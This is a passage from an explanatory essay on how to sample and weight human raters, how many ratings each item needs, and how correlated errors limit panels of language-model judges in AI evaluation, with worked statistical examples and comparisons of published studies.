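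Putting those two numbers into Meng's formula gives an error of about an eighth of a standard deviation, or 6 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. A random sample of about 63 labels would typically be as accurate, even though the biased sample would contain 50,000 labels if the population were a million. Meng warns that a larger biased sample makes us more confident in a wrong answer.

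More people drop out during a study. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) invited back about 1,000 people from an earlier OpenAI survey, and 685 returned. Suppose 60% of those who returned prefer reply A. If the original group was exactly 1,000 people, the share of the whole group that prefers A could be anywhere from 41% to 73%, depending on what the missing 315 think. The true share is probably nearer the middle of that range, but the returners' answers alone can't show that.

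The results depend on the prompts as well as the people. In PRISM, a small open model called Zephyr ranked highly when participants raised controversial subjects but not when they could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite. Using LMArena data, Caoui (2025) found in *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* that voters value complex language in answers about mathematics and code but mostly dislike it in practical advice. To estimate what the models are worth to consumers, Caoui therefore weighted the prompts to match the mix people send to ChatGPT.

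Raters also can't choose a reply that nobody offers them. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study from Meta, gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer comfort that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular reply. If every candidate reply is secular, even a perfectly representative sample of the population will appear to want secular comfort.

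*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* compared the choices of 15,000 people in five countries with what 21 models wrote by default. The models' English replies leaned so strongly towards secular and self-expressive values that their range included only 41% of the participants' scores. Only 15% of sets of four replies sampled in the usual way included at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four replies with diverse values raised this to 60%, which is much cheaper than recruiting more people.

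Some raters let a chatbot answer for them. Kirk and colleagues discouraged this in their instructions. HUMAINE used a language model to flag one-word and repetitive messages, and removed people after three warnings, which affected less than 1.6% of the sample. This check probably catches bored people more often than chatbots, because chatbots write long, fluent messages. If 20% of raters paste in the verdict of a chatbot that always prefers reply A, and everyone else splits evenly, A gets 60% of the votes. Adjusting for age or country won't remove this error, because the chatbot's verdict is recorded under the age and country of the rater who pasted it.

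### Weighting a sample to match the population

Poststratification can often correct for a sample with the wrong mix of people. Suppose half the population is young and half is old, but a sample of 1,000 contains 800 young people and 200 old people. In the sample, 70% of the young people and 40% of the old people approve of a model's reply.

| | Share of sample | Share of population | Approval | Weight per person |
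|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 80% | 50% | 70% | 0.625 |
| Old | 20% | 50% | 40% | 2.5 |

Young people make up 80% of the sample but only half of the population, and 70% of them approve, compared with 40% of old people. The raw approval rate is $0.8 \times 70\% + 0.2 \times 40\% = 64\%$. Weighting the groups by their shares of the population gives $0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 55\%$. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample, so an old person counts four times as much as a young one.

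The correction makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 200 people. A standard approximation for the number of randomly sampled people that a weighted sample is worth is

$$\frac{(w_1 + w_2 + \cdots + w_n)^2}{w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \cdots + w_n^2},$$

where $w_i$ is person $i$'s weight. In the example this is $1{,}000^2 / 1{,}562.5 = 640$. The margin of error grows from about 3.1 to 3.9 points, which is a small price for removing a bias of 9.

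Weighting a more lopsided sample loses much more precision. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were old, each would need a weight of 50, and the whole sample would be only as precise as an unweighted sample of about 40 people. Matching on several attributes at once soon leads to this problem, because four age groups, five regions, three levels of education and two genders make 120 combinations, and a sample of 1,000 will have few or no people in many of them.

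### Borrowing information for small groups

Multilevel regression is a way to estimate the views of groups with few members in the sample. It first predicts each group's average from its attributes, using everybody's data, and then adjusts the prediction towards what the group's own members said. In a simple version, the estimate is

$$\lambda\,\bar y_g + (1-\lambda)\,m_g, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n_g}{n_g + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

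Here $\bar y_g$ is the average answer of the group's $n_g$ raters and $m_g$ is the prediction. $\sigma^2$ is the variance among people within a group, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the groups' true averages around their predictions.

Suppose the regression predicts that 55% of a group approve of a reply, but 9 of the group's 10 raters approve. For a yes-or-no question, $\sigma^2$ is about 0.25, and if groups typically differ from the regression's predictions by 10 percentage points, $\tau^2$ is 0.01. Then $\lambda$ is 0.29 and the estimate is 65%. If 180 of 200 raters had approved, $\lambda$ would be 0.89 and the estimate 86%. The last step is to poststratify the groups' estimates.

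HUMAINE's leaderboard treats its adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics in a similar way, pulling them towards zero when there is little data. Because the adjustments are added together, the leaderboard will miss a taste that older Hispanic Republicans share if it isn't typical of older people, Hispanic people or Republicans. More generally, the method makes a small and unusual group look more ordinary than it is, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to protect such groups.

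### When the people who take part are different

All these corrections assume that, within each group, people who take part answer as those who don't would. Suppose that in both age groups of the earlier example, people who approve of the reply are twice as likely to join the study as people who disapprove. Approval in the sample is then 82% among the young and 57% among the old. Poststratification gives an overall approval of 70%, when the true figure is 55%. Adding more participants would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

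A sample's demographics could match the census exactly even if its answers were unrepresentative, so checking them would not reveal this bias. Weighting the answers by something closer to the cause of the bias, such as how often people use AI, might help. But this requires knowing how often the whole population uses AI, and that changes quickly.

HUMAINE's participants match the census in age, ethnicity and politics after weighting. But they had all joined Prolific and were willing to chat with two models for about 15 minutes in return for roughly £2.25. People who distrust chatbots may therefore be rare among them in every age group.

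### What the large collections did

Meta also released a dataset of ratings, called Community Alignment, with its study. The table compares it with PRISM, HUMAINE and the survey behind OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025).

| Collection | People | Recruitment | Matched to the population by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500, born in 75 countries | paid, through Prolific | age, ethnicity and gender, in the UK and US samples only |
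| Community Alignment | 3,603 in five countries | paid, through a data-labelling platform | age, gender and ethnicity, for 2,215 of them |
| OpenAI's survey | about 1,000 in 19 countries | had to read English | no stated attributes |
| HUMAINE | 23,404 in the UK and US | paid, through Prolific | age, ethnicity and politics |

PRISM's models are three years old, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but two of its results apply to sampling in general. Panels of 100 people disagreed so much with one another that almost any of the ten best models could come first. The model Americans chose most often was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared beside three others, so no panel could have found a model that suited most people.

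Community Alignment is stronger on language, with 66% of its comparisons in languages other than English, against 1% in PRISM. Its paper avoids calling the 2,215 people "representative" and reserves the word for the separate survey of 15,000, for which the polling company YouGov also matched people on education and region. The distinction is sensible, but YouGov largely draws on people who have volunteered to answer surveys, so even the better sample depends on the assumption about people who don't take part.

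OpenAI compared public opinion with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants ranked four replies to each of up to 20 prompts, and a version of GPT-5 ranked the same replies according to the Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time, and less often on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories.

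That 80% is weaker support for the Spec than it looks. OpenAI chose the prompts, and acknowledges that this shaped the answers and that requiring English biased the selection of participants. It also points out that the ranking model had been trained on data about human preferences, which may partly explain why its rankings matched people's. A third of the participants lived in the US, a far larger share than the US has of the world's population or, probably, of OpenAI's users.

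In the follow-up, Hitzig and colleagues turned participants' own criteria for a good reply into short scoring guides. They warn that these often reflect the dominant views in the pool, because the guides keep only the highest-rated criteria that don't conflict. An unbalanced sample does extra harm here, since a view that is underrepresented in the sample may be left out of the guide entirely.

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tried to correct PRISM's sample with a method used to select citizens' assemblies. A program finds panels that match US adults on seven attributes, including religion, education and marital status, to within a tenth of each target share. It then picks one by a lottery designed to make the lowest individual chance of selection as high as possible. The largest panel that met every quota had 145 members, so strict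 matching may leave little of a convenience sample.

Sana and colleagues trained some language models on the panel's ratings and others on everyone's ratings, weighted by each person's chance of being selected for the panel. Both kinds fitted the principles that Americans had drafted for Collective Constitutional AI better than models trained on the unweighted pool, and the panel's models did best. But the weighted method is equivalent to averaging the training objective over all the panels that the lottery might draw, so the panel's advantage over it may be due to chance. The panel's members also didn't all live in the US, so a married Catholic from Chile could fill a place meant for a married Catholic from Ohio.

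### Volunteers on public leaderboards

Nobody recruits the voters on Arena. Early in the site's life, *Chatbot Arena* (2024) expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. The audience has surely broadened since, but the site's public data don't include voters' ages, occupations or politics, so outsiders can't weight the votes to match any population. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site has safeguards such as bot detection and limits on votes per network address. These make rankings harder to rig, but they don't make the voters representative of a wider population.

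*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar site run by the French government. By February 2026 it had collected over 250,000 votes, and about 89% of its prompts were in French. Visitors receive no pay and need no account, so newcomers can easily take part, but the site has almost no information about them. Schools and universities use it heavily, and an online course was expected to bring in over 1.5 million students during 2026. The ranking could therefore change because the voters became younger, and nobody could distinguish this from a change in the models.

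Volunteers have advantages over paid participants, because they ask questions they want answered and have no reason to hurry through a task for money. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* criticises Arena for relying on self-selected voters, but Prolific's paid participants select themselves too. The paper's authors work for Prolific, which sells access to those participants.

Evidence is mixed on whether volunteers and paid panels judge models differently. Kirk and colleagues applied one ranking method to both PRISM and Arena votes, and found that OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM. The cause may be PRISM's design rather than its raters, because it steered people towards controversial subjects and told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro came first both in HUMAINE, with a 95.6% probability of being the best model, and in the LMArena votes that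 Haghtalab and colleagues used. A model with a large lead can evidently stay first even when the voters are very different. There is less reason to expect such agreement further down the list, where the scores are close and HUMAINE's age groups disagreed.

### Testing whether a panel is representative enough

The best test of whether a panel's answers represent a population would be to give the same items to the panel and to a probability sample, in which everyone in the population has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Researchers might draw home addresses at random, visit or write to people several times, and lend a tablet to anyone who needs one. This is expensive, but a developer could do it for a hundred items and use the cheaper panel for the rest. Meta's two groups might have provided such a comparison, but the researchers used different methods to produce the replies that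 each group chose between.

The two samples should also rate the items in the same weeks. Chen and colleagues found that people who began voting on Arena later were harsher from their first recorded vote, even on models that hadn't changed. A gap between a panel from January and a random sample from September might therefore reflect rising standards. Including some fixed pairs of old replies would help separate rising standards from differences between the samples. In the Arena data, adjusting for the trend in votes on other models cut the average monthly rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points to 0.19.

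If a weighted panel has an effective sample size of 640 and the random sample has 1,000 people, chance can produce a gap between the samples of up to about 5 points on an evenly divided item. Smaller gaps in the same direction, such as the panel liking cautious replies more on most items, would be better evidence of bias. They would not be conclusive, because the same people rate every item.

The acceptable gap between the panel and the random sample depends on the decision. If the test shows that the panel is usually within 5 percentage points of the random sample, a 65% preference for one reply is safe to rely on, but a leaderboard lead that amounts to winning 51% of comparisons is not. Dai suggests reading no more than one significant figure into a poll, which seems about right for most untested rating panels.

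Random selection is also only a partial solution, because many of the people selected will refuse. Researchers can at least count the refusals, offer some of the refusers more money, and check whether those who then agree give different answers from those who agreed at first. They can't do this with an open website, because nobody knows who saw the invitation and ignored it.

To survey the landlord's applicants, the developer of the landlord's software could draw conversations at random from the software's records and ask each applicant what they thought of the reply. A list of addresses would not help, because no register records whose enquiries a chatbot has answered.

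## How many raters each item needs

Once developers have chosen whom to ask, they have to decide how many people should rate each item. With money for 1,000 ratings, they can collect one rating on each of 1,000 replies or 50 ratings on each of 20. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) compares this choice to judging a restaurant: 1,000 people can each try one meal, or 20 people can all try the same 50 meals. These options differ in both the number of opinions per meal and the total number of people. The two numbers have different effects, and much of the confusion about how many raters to use comes from mixing them up.

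### Where the custom of three to five comes from

Benchmark makers often collect three to five ratings per item and keep only the majority label. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) traces this number to a 2008 study of cheap labels from non-experts, which came from research on machine learning in general, not on comparing finished models.

Five raters per item is a sensible number if each item has a correct answer that most people can find. If raters are independent and each is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time with three raters, 94% with five, and 97% with seven. After five, the money is better spent on rating another item.

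Many researchers have used fewer raters. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (2021) examined 45 machine-learning papers that involved new human labelling. It found the number of labellers per item in only 14 of them, and none of those 14 used more than three.

### The variance of a mean score

Suppose $K$ raters each score a model's replies to the same $N$ prompts. We can write rater $j$'s score for reply $i$ as

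$$X_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average we want to know, over all the prompts and raters we might have used. The term $a_i$ is how far reply $i$ is above or below average, $b_j$ is how generous rater $j$ is, and $e_{ij}$ is everything else, such as a mistake or a rater's particular liking for that reply.

The mean of all $NK$ scores equals $\mu$ plus the mean of the $N$ item terms, the mean of the $K$ rater terms and the mean of the $NK$ residual terms. If we draw items and raters at random and the terms are independent, their variances add:

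$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{K} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}.$$

Adding more prompts does not change the middle term, because five raters who happen to be generous will be just as generous on the next thousand replies.

Let the item variance be 1, the rater variance 0.25 and the residual variance 1, with a budget of 1,000 ratings.

| Design | From items | From raters | Residual | Total |
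|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 items, 5 raters | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| About 63 items, 16 raters | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 20 items, 50 raters | 0.050 | 0.005 | 0.001 | 0.056 |

The best design makes items and raters contribute equally to the variance, which here means using four times as many items as raters. Even then, increasing the number of ratings to 4,000, with about 126 items and 32 raters, only halves the variance. Psychologists face the same problem when they show a sample of words to a sample of people. For reaction-time experiments, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018), in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, recommend at least 1,600 observations per condition, such as 40 people by 40 words.

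### Fresh raters for each item

If new raters judge every item, their generosity averages out over $NK$ people instead of $K$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar X) = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_e^2}{NK}.$$

With 1,000 ratings, the last term is 0.00125 however we divide them among items, so using more items always lowers the variance. With 200 items and five fresh raters for each, the variance is 0.006, about a ninth of what it was when the same five raters rated every item. With 1,000 items and one rater each, it is 0.002.

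Recruiting 1,000 people to give one rating each is rarely practical, but having 50 raters give 20 ratings each is a good compromise if they rate different items. The variance of the mean score is 0.056 if they all judge the same 20 items, but only $0.001 + 0.005 + 0.001 = 0.007$ if no two raters share an item. For a mean score, it is important to have many raters but wasteful to have them all judge the same items.

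Some evidence from real ratings supports this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that one rating on each of $n$ documents gave more stable rankings than two ratings on each of $n/2$. However, it compared only one rating per document with two, and a single rating can't show whether people disagree about an item.

### Raters who favour different models

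When the same raters judge two models on the same prompts, a generous rater raises both scores, so the generosity cancels in the difference between them. The formula still applies to that difference, but $b_j$ now measures how much more rater $j$ favours one model than other people do, for instance because rater $j$ likes long replies and that model writes longer ones.

*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) shows how badly a small panel of raters can distort a ranking. Three fluent Bangla speakers scored the emojis that eight models had chosen to sum up 290 sentences. A conventional test, which treats only the sentences as a sample, found significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that also treated the three raters as a sample found none. One rater's ranking closely followed how many emojis each model used, and another's did not. Leaving out one rater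 changed the winner in two of the three cases, and Claude 3 Haiku ranged from first place to last.

To plan a better study, they used a standard measure of reliability, which Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, also recommends for evaluating AI:

$$G = \frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_m^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{mi}^2}{N} + \dfrac{\sigma_{mr}^2}{K} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{NK}}.$$

Here $\sigma_m^2$ is the real variance between models, $\sigma_{mi}^2$ reflects models doing better on some items than others, and $\sigma_{mr}^2$ reflects raters favouring different models. $G$ is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from real differences between the models. Sadab and Sakhawat estimated that $G$ was 0.34 and that reaching the customary 0.8 would take 27 raters. With three raters, $G$ would stay below 0.8 however many sentences they rated.

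Even 27 raters may be too few. The raters disagreed so much about the models that we would expect differences this large between the models' averages even if the models were equally good. The usual estimate of $\sigma_m^2$ is then zero, and no number of raters can reliably rank equally good models. Choosing emojis is an unusually subjective task, so most evaluations should need fewer raters than this one.

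But a more conventional leaderboard needed more raters. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of synthetic speech in Indian languages, found that rankings became stable, meaning they had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the full ranking, with 100 to 200 raters in total. The order of the systems became stable before their scores did, so small score gaps between neighbouring systems were still unreliable.

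### Simulating the trade-off

Very few datasets have enough ratings per item to test different designs directly, so researchers at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology have simulated them. Their models label text, for example as toxic or not, and the question is which model's labels better match people's. In outline, the simulations work as follows:

1. Fit a probability distribution to the ratings in a real dataset, so that a computer can generate as many artificial ratings as needed.
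2. Draw the human ratings and model A's labels from the same distribution, which makes A as good as possible.
3. Add random noise to model B's labels, which makes B slightly worse.
4. See whether a significance test detects that A is better, for various numbers of items and raters.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that, for numerical scores, five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common measures. With 1,000 items, the difference in average error between the models' scores was significant only with at least 25 raters per item.

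*Forest vs Tree* extended the method to categorical ratings and found that fewer ratings were enough. On every dataset, at least one measure could separate the models with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the designs that needed the fewest ratings almost always had more than ten raters per item. The best design varied a lot by measure, however. On data modelled on DICES, the collection of chatbot safety ratings, comparing answers with the majority label took 1,000 ratings and worked best with one rater per conversation, while comparing the whole distribution of answers took 500 ratings and worked best with 80.

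The second design covers only about six conversations. It works in the simulation because the noise in B's labels affects every conversation. A real model might fail only on medical questions, and six conversations could easily include no medical questions. More than ten raters per item is a reasonable target for a study of disagreement, but copying the most extreme designs would be a mistake.

### Tracking raters from one item to the next

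Those simulations treated ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody had rated more than one. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption. Instead of fitting a distribution, they built artificial datasets by drawing real ratings at random, with replacement. They did this in three ways:

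- **Items and raters.** Draw a set of items and a set of raters, and use those raters' ratings of all those items. This requires everyone to have rated everything, as in DICES.
- **Raters within each item.** Draw items, then draw raters separately for each item from the people who rated it. This ignores the fact that the same person rated other items. They applied it to DICES, to D3CODE and to the toxicity ratings that Gordon and colleagues used for jury learning.
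- **Batches.** Draw batches of items, then items from each batch, then raters from the people who rated that batch. This suits the toxicity data, in which the same people had rated 20 comments at a time.

Drawing items and raters separately is an older idea, which *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (2007) developed for tables of data. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) shows that resampling individual ratings as if they were unrelated can greatly underestimate the variance. In the earlier example of 200 items and five raters, this method would give a standard error of about 0.05 when the true one is 0.24.

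The table gives the smallest budget at which the simulated test detected that A was better. Noise is the share of B's labels that the researchers changed at random. "Average error" compares distributions of labels.

| Data and measure | Noise | Ignoring who rated what | Tracking raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 | 2,500 |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxicity, average error | 30% | 500 | 1,000 |
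| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 | not detected with 50,000 |
| DICES, average error | 20% | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Ignoring raters' identities made results look more certain than they were. With the budget held at 5,000, the $p$-value (roughly, the chance of seeing such a result if the models were equally good) was 0.019 when identities were ignored and 0.045 when they were tracked, the latter just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

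The fivefold rise for accuracy on the toxicity data is approximate, because only certain budgets were tested, such as 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500. The true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. It occurs because batching reduces the number of raters at a given budget. The best design had one rating per comment, so when each person rates a batch of 20 comments, a budget of 500 ratings covers only 25 people, and a budget of 2,500 covers 125.

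### A majority label or the whole distribution

Estimating the share of people who hold a view can take many more raters than finding the majority view. Suppose 80% of people would call a reply unsafe. A majority of five raters will agree with them 94% of the time, because only three of the five need to say "unsafe". But the share of the five who say "unsafe" has a standard error of 18 percentage points, so it could easily be 60% or 100%. Reducing the standard error to 5 points takes 64 raters.

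A small group of raters reliably finds the majority label only when a large majority of people agree. If the population splits 55 to 45, five raters find the true majority 59% of the time, and finding it 95% of the time takes about 270 raters. Closely split items are common in safety work. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023), about a quarter of 990 conversations had between 15 and 25 votes on each side.

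A developer who only wants to know which of two models matches the majority more often can tolerate many wrong labels. Suppose there are two possible labels, model A matches the majority on 5 percentage points more items than model B, and each rater disagrees with the majority 20% of the time. Using one rating per item shrinks the measured gap to 3 points, while using the majority vote of five raters shrinks it to 4.4. But with the same budget, single ratings cover five times as many items, which cuts the random error by a factor of 2.2. Relative to its random error, the 3-point gap is therefore about one and a half times as large as the 4.4-point gap.

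A single rating per item can't show how opinions are distributed, because it always looks like unanimity. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) trained models on random subsets of the 100 labels collected for each of the language puzzles. About ten labels per item achieved 87% to 95% of the possible improvement in matching people's answers, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50 labels. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) found that 15 to 20 labels approximated the answers of 1,000 workers well. Both studies concern training, where errors on individual items partly cancel out, so anyone publishing the level of support for one particular reply should plan on more labels.

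Collecting many ratings per item and keeping only the majority label is wasteful. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) calculates that for a common type of statistical model, replacing $m$ ratings with their majority label cuts the information by a factor of about $\sqrt m$. With 25 ratings per item, the majority labels contain roughly a fifth of the information in the full set. On most items the majority label is the same whether 70% or 95% of people agreed, so only the labels on close items still provide much information.

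### Small and intersecting groups

If a fifth of the raters are over 60 and half are women, a panel of twenty will typically include two women over 60. The margin of error on an evenly divided item is about 14 percentage points with 50 raters and 31 with ten, and it is meaningless with only two.

Adding items makes a group's mean only a little more precise, because it doesn't reduce the variance between the group's raters. In the design with 63 items and 16 raters, the standard error is 0.18 for the overall mean and 0.29 for the mean of a group with four of those raters. With unlimited items, the group's standard error would still be 0.25.

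Comparing groups is harder still. If a group makes up a share $s$ of $n$ raters, and the raters' averages have variance $\sigma^2$, the gap between the group and everyone else has variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\,s\,(1-s)}.$$

An item's average rating from $n$ raters has variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single rating. To measure the gap between one group's average and everyone else's with the same precision, a study needs 4 times as many raters if the group is half the sample, about 11 times as many if it is a tenth, and about 101 times as many if it is a hundredth. If two unrelated groups each make up a tenth of the sample, raters who belong to both make up about a hundredth.

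The developer needs far fewer raters if it recruits extra people from the group. If a tenth of the population supplies half the raters, the multiplier falls from 11 to 4. Weighting the sample back to the population then makes the overall average less precise, so it needs 64% more raters to be as precise as before. Recruiting extra people is usually worth it for one or two groups that the developer chose in advance. It doesn't prevent chance findings in a report that divides people into 40 groups, where on average two will differ "significantly" from everyone else even if no real differences exist. The study that tracked raters leaves demographic groups to future work.

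### What the simulations leave out

The most serious problem is that the simulations make model B worse than A in a random way, which leaves out any reason a rater might have to prefer B. Real models' responses differ in length, tone and caution, and people have different tastes in all three. In the emoji study, such differences between raters made the ranking worthless. The simulations may therefore underestimate how many raters are needed to compare chatbots, even when they track which raters rated which items.

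Each simulated model gives as many answers per item as there are human raters. Adding raters therefore improves the measurement of both the models and the people, and a developer whose model gives one fixed answer will gain less. For written replies, people would rate each model's output directly instead of supplying labels for it to match. Homan and colleagues explain how to adapt the method to these ratings, but their results are for label matching.

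The toxicity data have only five ratings per comment, so resampling them to get 20 raters mostly repeats the same people and adds no new opinions. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results began to resemble those for toxicity. The finding that one rating per comment is often best for the toxicity data may therefore partly reflect how few ratings there were to draw from.

The simulations all assume that a person's three-hundredth rating is as careful as their first and costs the same as a new recruit's first rating. In practice, raters get tired, which is a reason to spread the work over more people, but recruiting and training each person costs money, which is a reason to use fewer. The researchers also did not test their recommended designs by collecting new data, which *Forest vs Tree* attributes to the cost.

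A pilot study can replace some of these assumptions with measurements. If 30 people each compare the same two models on the same 30 prompts, the 900 answers give a rough estimate of how much the preference varies between people and between prompts. Researchers can then use the formula to help decide how to divide the main budget. Giving each person the prompts in a different random order would also show whether their answers change as they get tired.

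## Panels of language models as judges

Many developers use language models to rate the quality or safety of outputs, because these model judges don't tire as human raters do and can judge ten thousand replies overnight. But a single judge may be biased towards long replies, the first of two replies, or its own writing. Researchers hope to reduce these biases by combining the judgements of several models from different companies.

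Pat Verga and colleagues argued for using panels of language models as judges in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024). They reported that a panel of small, varied models outperformed a single large judge on six datasets and cost much less.

The savings over human raters are even larger. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) describes a panel that Amazon used to check product data. Seven models, each with three different prompts, made up 21 judges. They decided whether the descriptions of 12,726 products supported a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicted it, or did neither. The 267,246 verdicts cost $290.50, or about a tenth of a cent each. A single human label for each product would have cost about $1,270 at the ten cents per text that Schaekermann and colleagues (2018) paid people in their experiment.

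Model judges also nearly always repeat their verdicts when run again with the same settings. This makes results easy to reproduce, but it means that asking the same judge twice adds almost no evidence. A developer who wants more evidence needs different judges, and there are far fewer strong language models than people.

### Learning which judges to trust

The simplest panel gives every judge one vote. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, instead estimate each judge's reliability without human labels. They give each judge its own multiplier in the Bradley–Terry model, the same adjustment used to allow for careless human raters. Unlike most human raters, a model judge can report a probability, such as 70%, that one reply is better, instead of just choosing one. The researchers ask each judge about each pair in both orders, average the answers to cancel any preference for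 the first reply, and then find the scores and multipliers that best fit all the probabilities.

Qian and colleagues tested a Bradley–Terry model that learns a multiplier for each judge, using eight small open models that compared summaries of news articles. Averaging the judges' probabilities produced a ranking with a correlation of 0.45 with human scores. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which weights judges equally, raised this to 0.49, and the learned multipliers raised it to 0.50. But the best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, also reached 0.50 on its own, so the learned multipliers are mainly useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge is best.

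The multipliers also measure consistency more than accuracy. They had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed a cycle, and 0.72 with how well the judge agreed with people. A judge that always prefers the longer summary never forms a cycle, so the method will give it a high multiplier. Qian and colleagues warn that better agreement with people doesn't show that the judges' shared biases are gone.

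### How often judges are wrong together

Kohli took nine judges from seven companies and measured how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. The judges, which included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 1,000 puzzles from each of the three collections that 100 people had labelled. Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

Kohli looked most closely at one of the two collections about pairs of sentences, where the average judge was wrong on 32% of the puzzles. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 10% of puzzles. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli found between judges' errors, they would both be wrong on about 19%. By the effective-votes formula, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones.

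All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 puzzles. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on fewer than one puzzle. About half of the mistakes on those 51 puzzles were wrong answers of "contradiction", so the models seem to share a looser idea of contradiction than people have.

The table compares Kohli's results with those from Amazon's panel. The fourth row gives results on a standard test for judges in which one of two replies is known to be better.

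| Task | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Panel's accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first collection | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| Sentence pairs, second collection | 0.35 | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Explanations of a story | 0.33 | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Better of two replies | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Product claims (21 judges) | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% | 92.1% |

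In the first four rows, the panel only matches its best member or does worse. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify the best judge without an answer key. Still, on the first collection, removing a judge improved the panel's accuracy in six of nine cases.

Kohli tried several ways to make the judges more independent. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and making the judges' answers more random all left the effective number of votes at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9. Keeping only the best judge from each company also lowered it to 1.9, because the better judges tended to fail on the same puzzles. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which Kohli could do only because the correct answers were known, raised the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 72.2%.

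Some of these "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. Only 18% of the puzzles in the first collection had at least 80% agreement among people, so when the judges made the same error, they were often disagreeing with only a narrow human majority. But the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the clearer puzzles, and even fewer on the test with known answers. Ten human labels for the same puzzles were worth four to six votes, although this comparison favours people because their own majority defined the right answer.

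All nine judges are older than today's leading models, which probably make fewer mistakes on such puzzles. But the result for the best judge from each company gives some reason to doubt that the newer models' remaining mistakes overlap less.

In Amazon's panel, errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges that used the same model with different prompts. The correlation was still 0.34, almost two thirds as high, between judges that used models from different companies. Kohli's most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60.

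Amazon's panel nevertheless beat its best member by about three points. A panel with only 2.6 effective votes can do this, because the number of effective votes doesn't determine how often the majority is right. But the scoring favoured the panel. Each product came with a label from the program that had generated its description, and an expert checked only the 1,416 products where the panel's majority contradicted the label. Scarinci and colleagues accepted all the other labels as correct. If the majority wrongly agreed with one of those labels, a judge that correctly disagreed was therefore counted as wrong.

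An audit of 400 accepted labels found 12 errors, all on products the judges had disagreed about. This implies about 270 undetected errors in total, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge may have been right about some of those products, so it could be roughly as accurate as the panel.

### Comparing judges with people who disagree

*Artificial Hivemind* collected human scores for 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared the average scores with those of six reward models and four model judges. The correlation was lower for replies that people disagreed about and for replies that people rated about as highly as one another.

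Part of this drop is statistical, because replies with nearly the same average human score leave little variation for a judge to predict. An additional human rater would struggle too, so we have to give a person the same test to find out whether model judges are worse than people on such replies.

He, Shan and colleagues did this with three collections of ratings from software engineering in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026). Researchers usually take the median of the human scores for each item, measure how well the judge agrees with it, and compare the result with how well individual people agree with one another. This comparison favours the judge, because a median contains less random error than one person's score.

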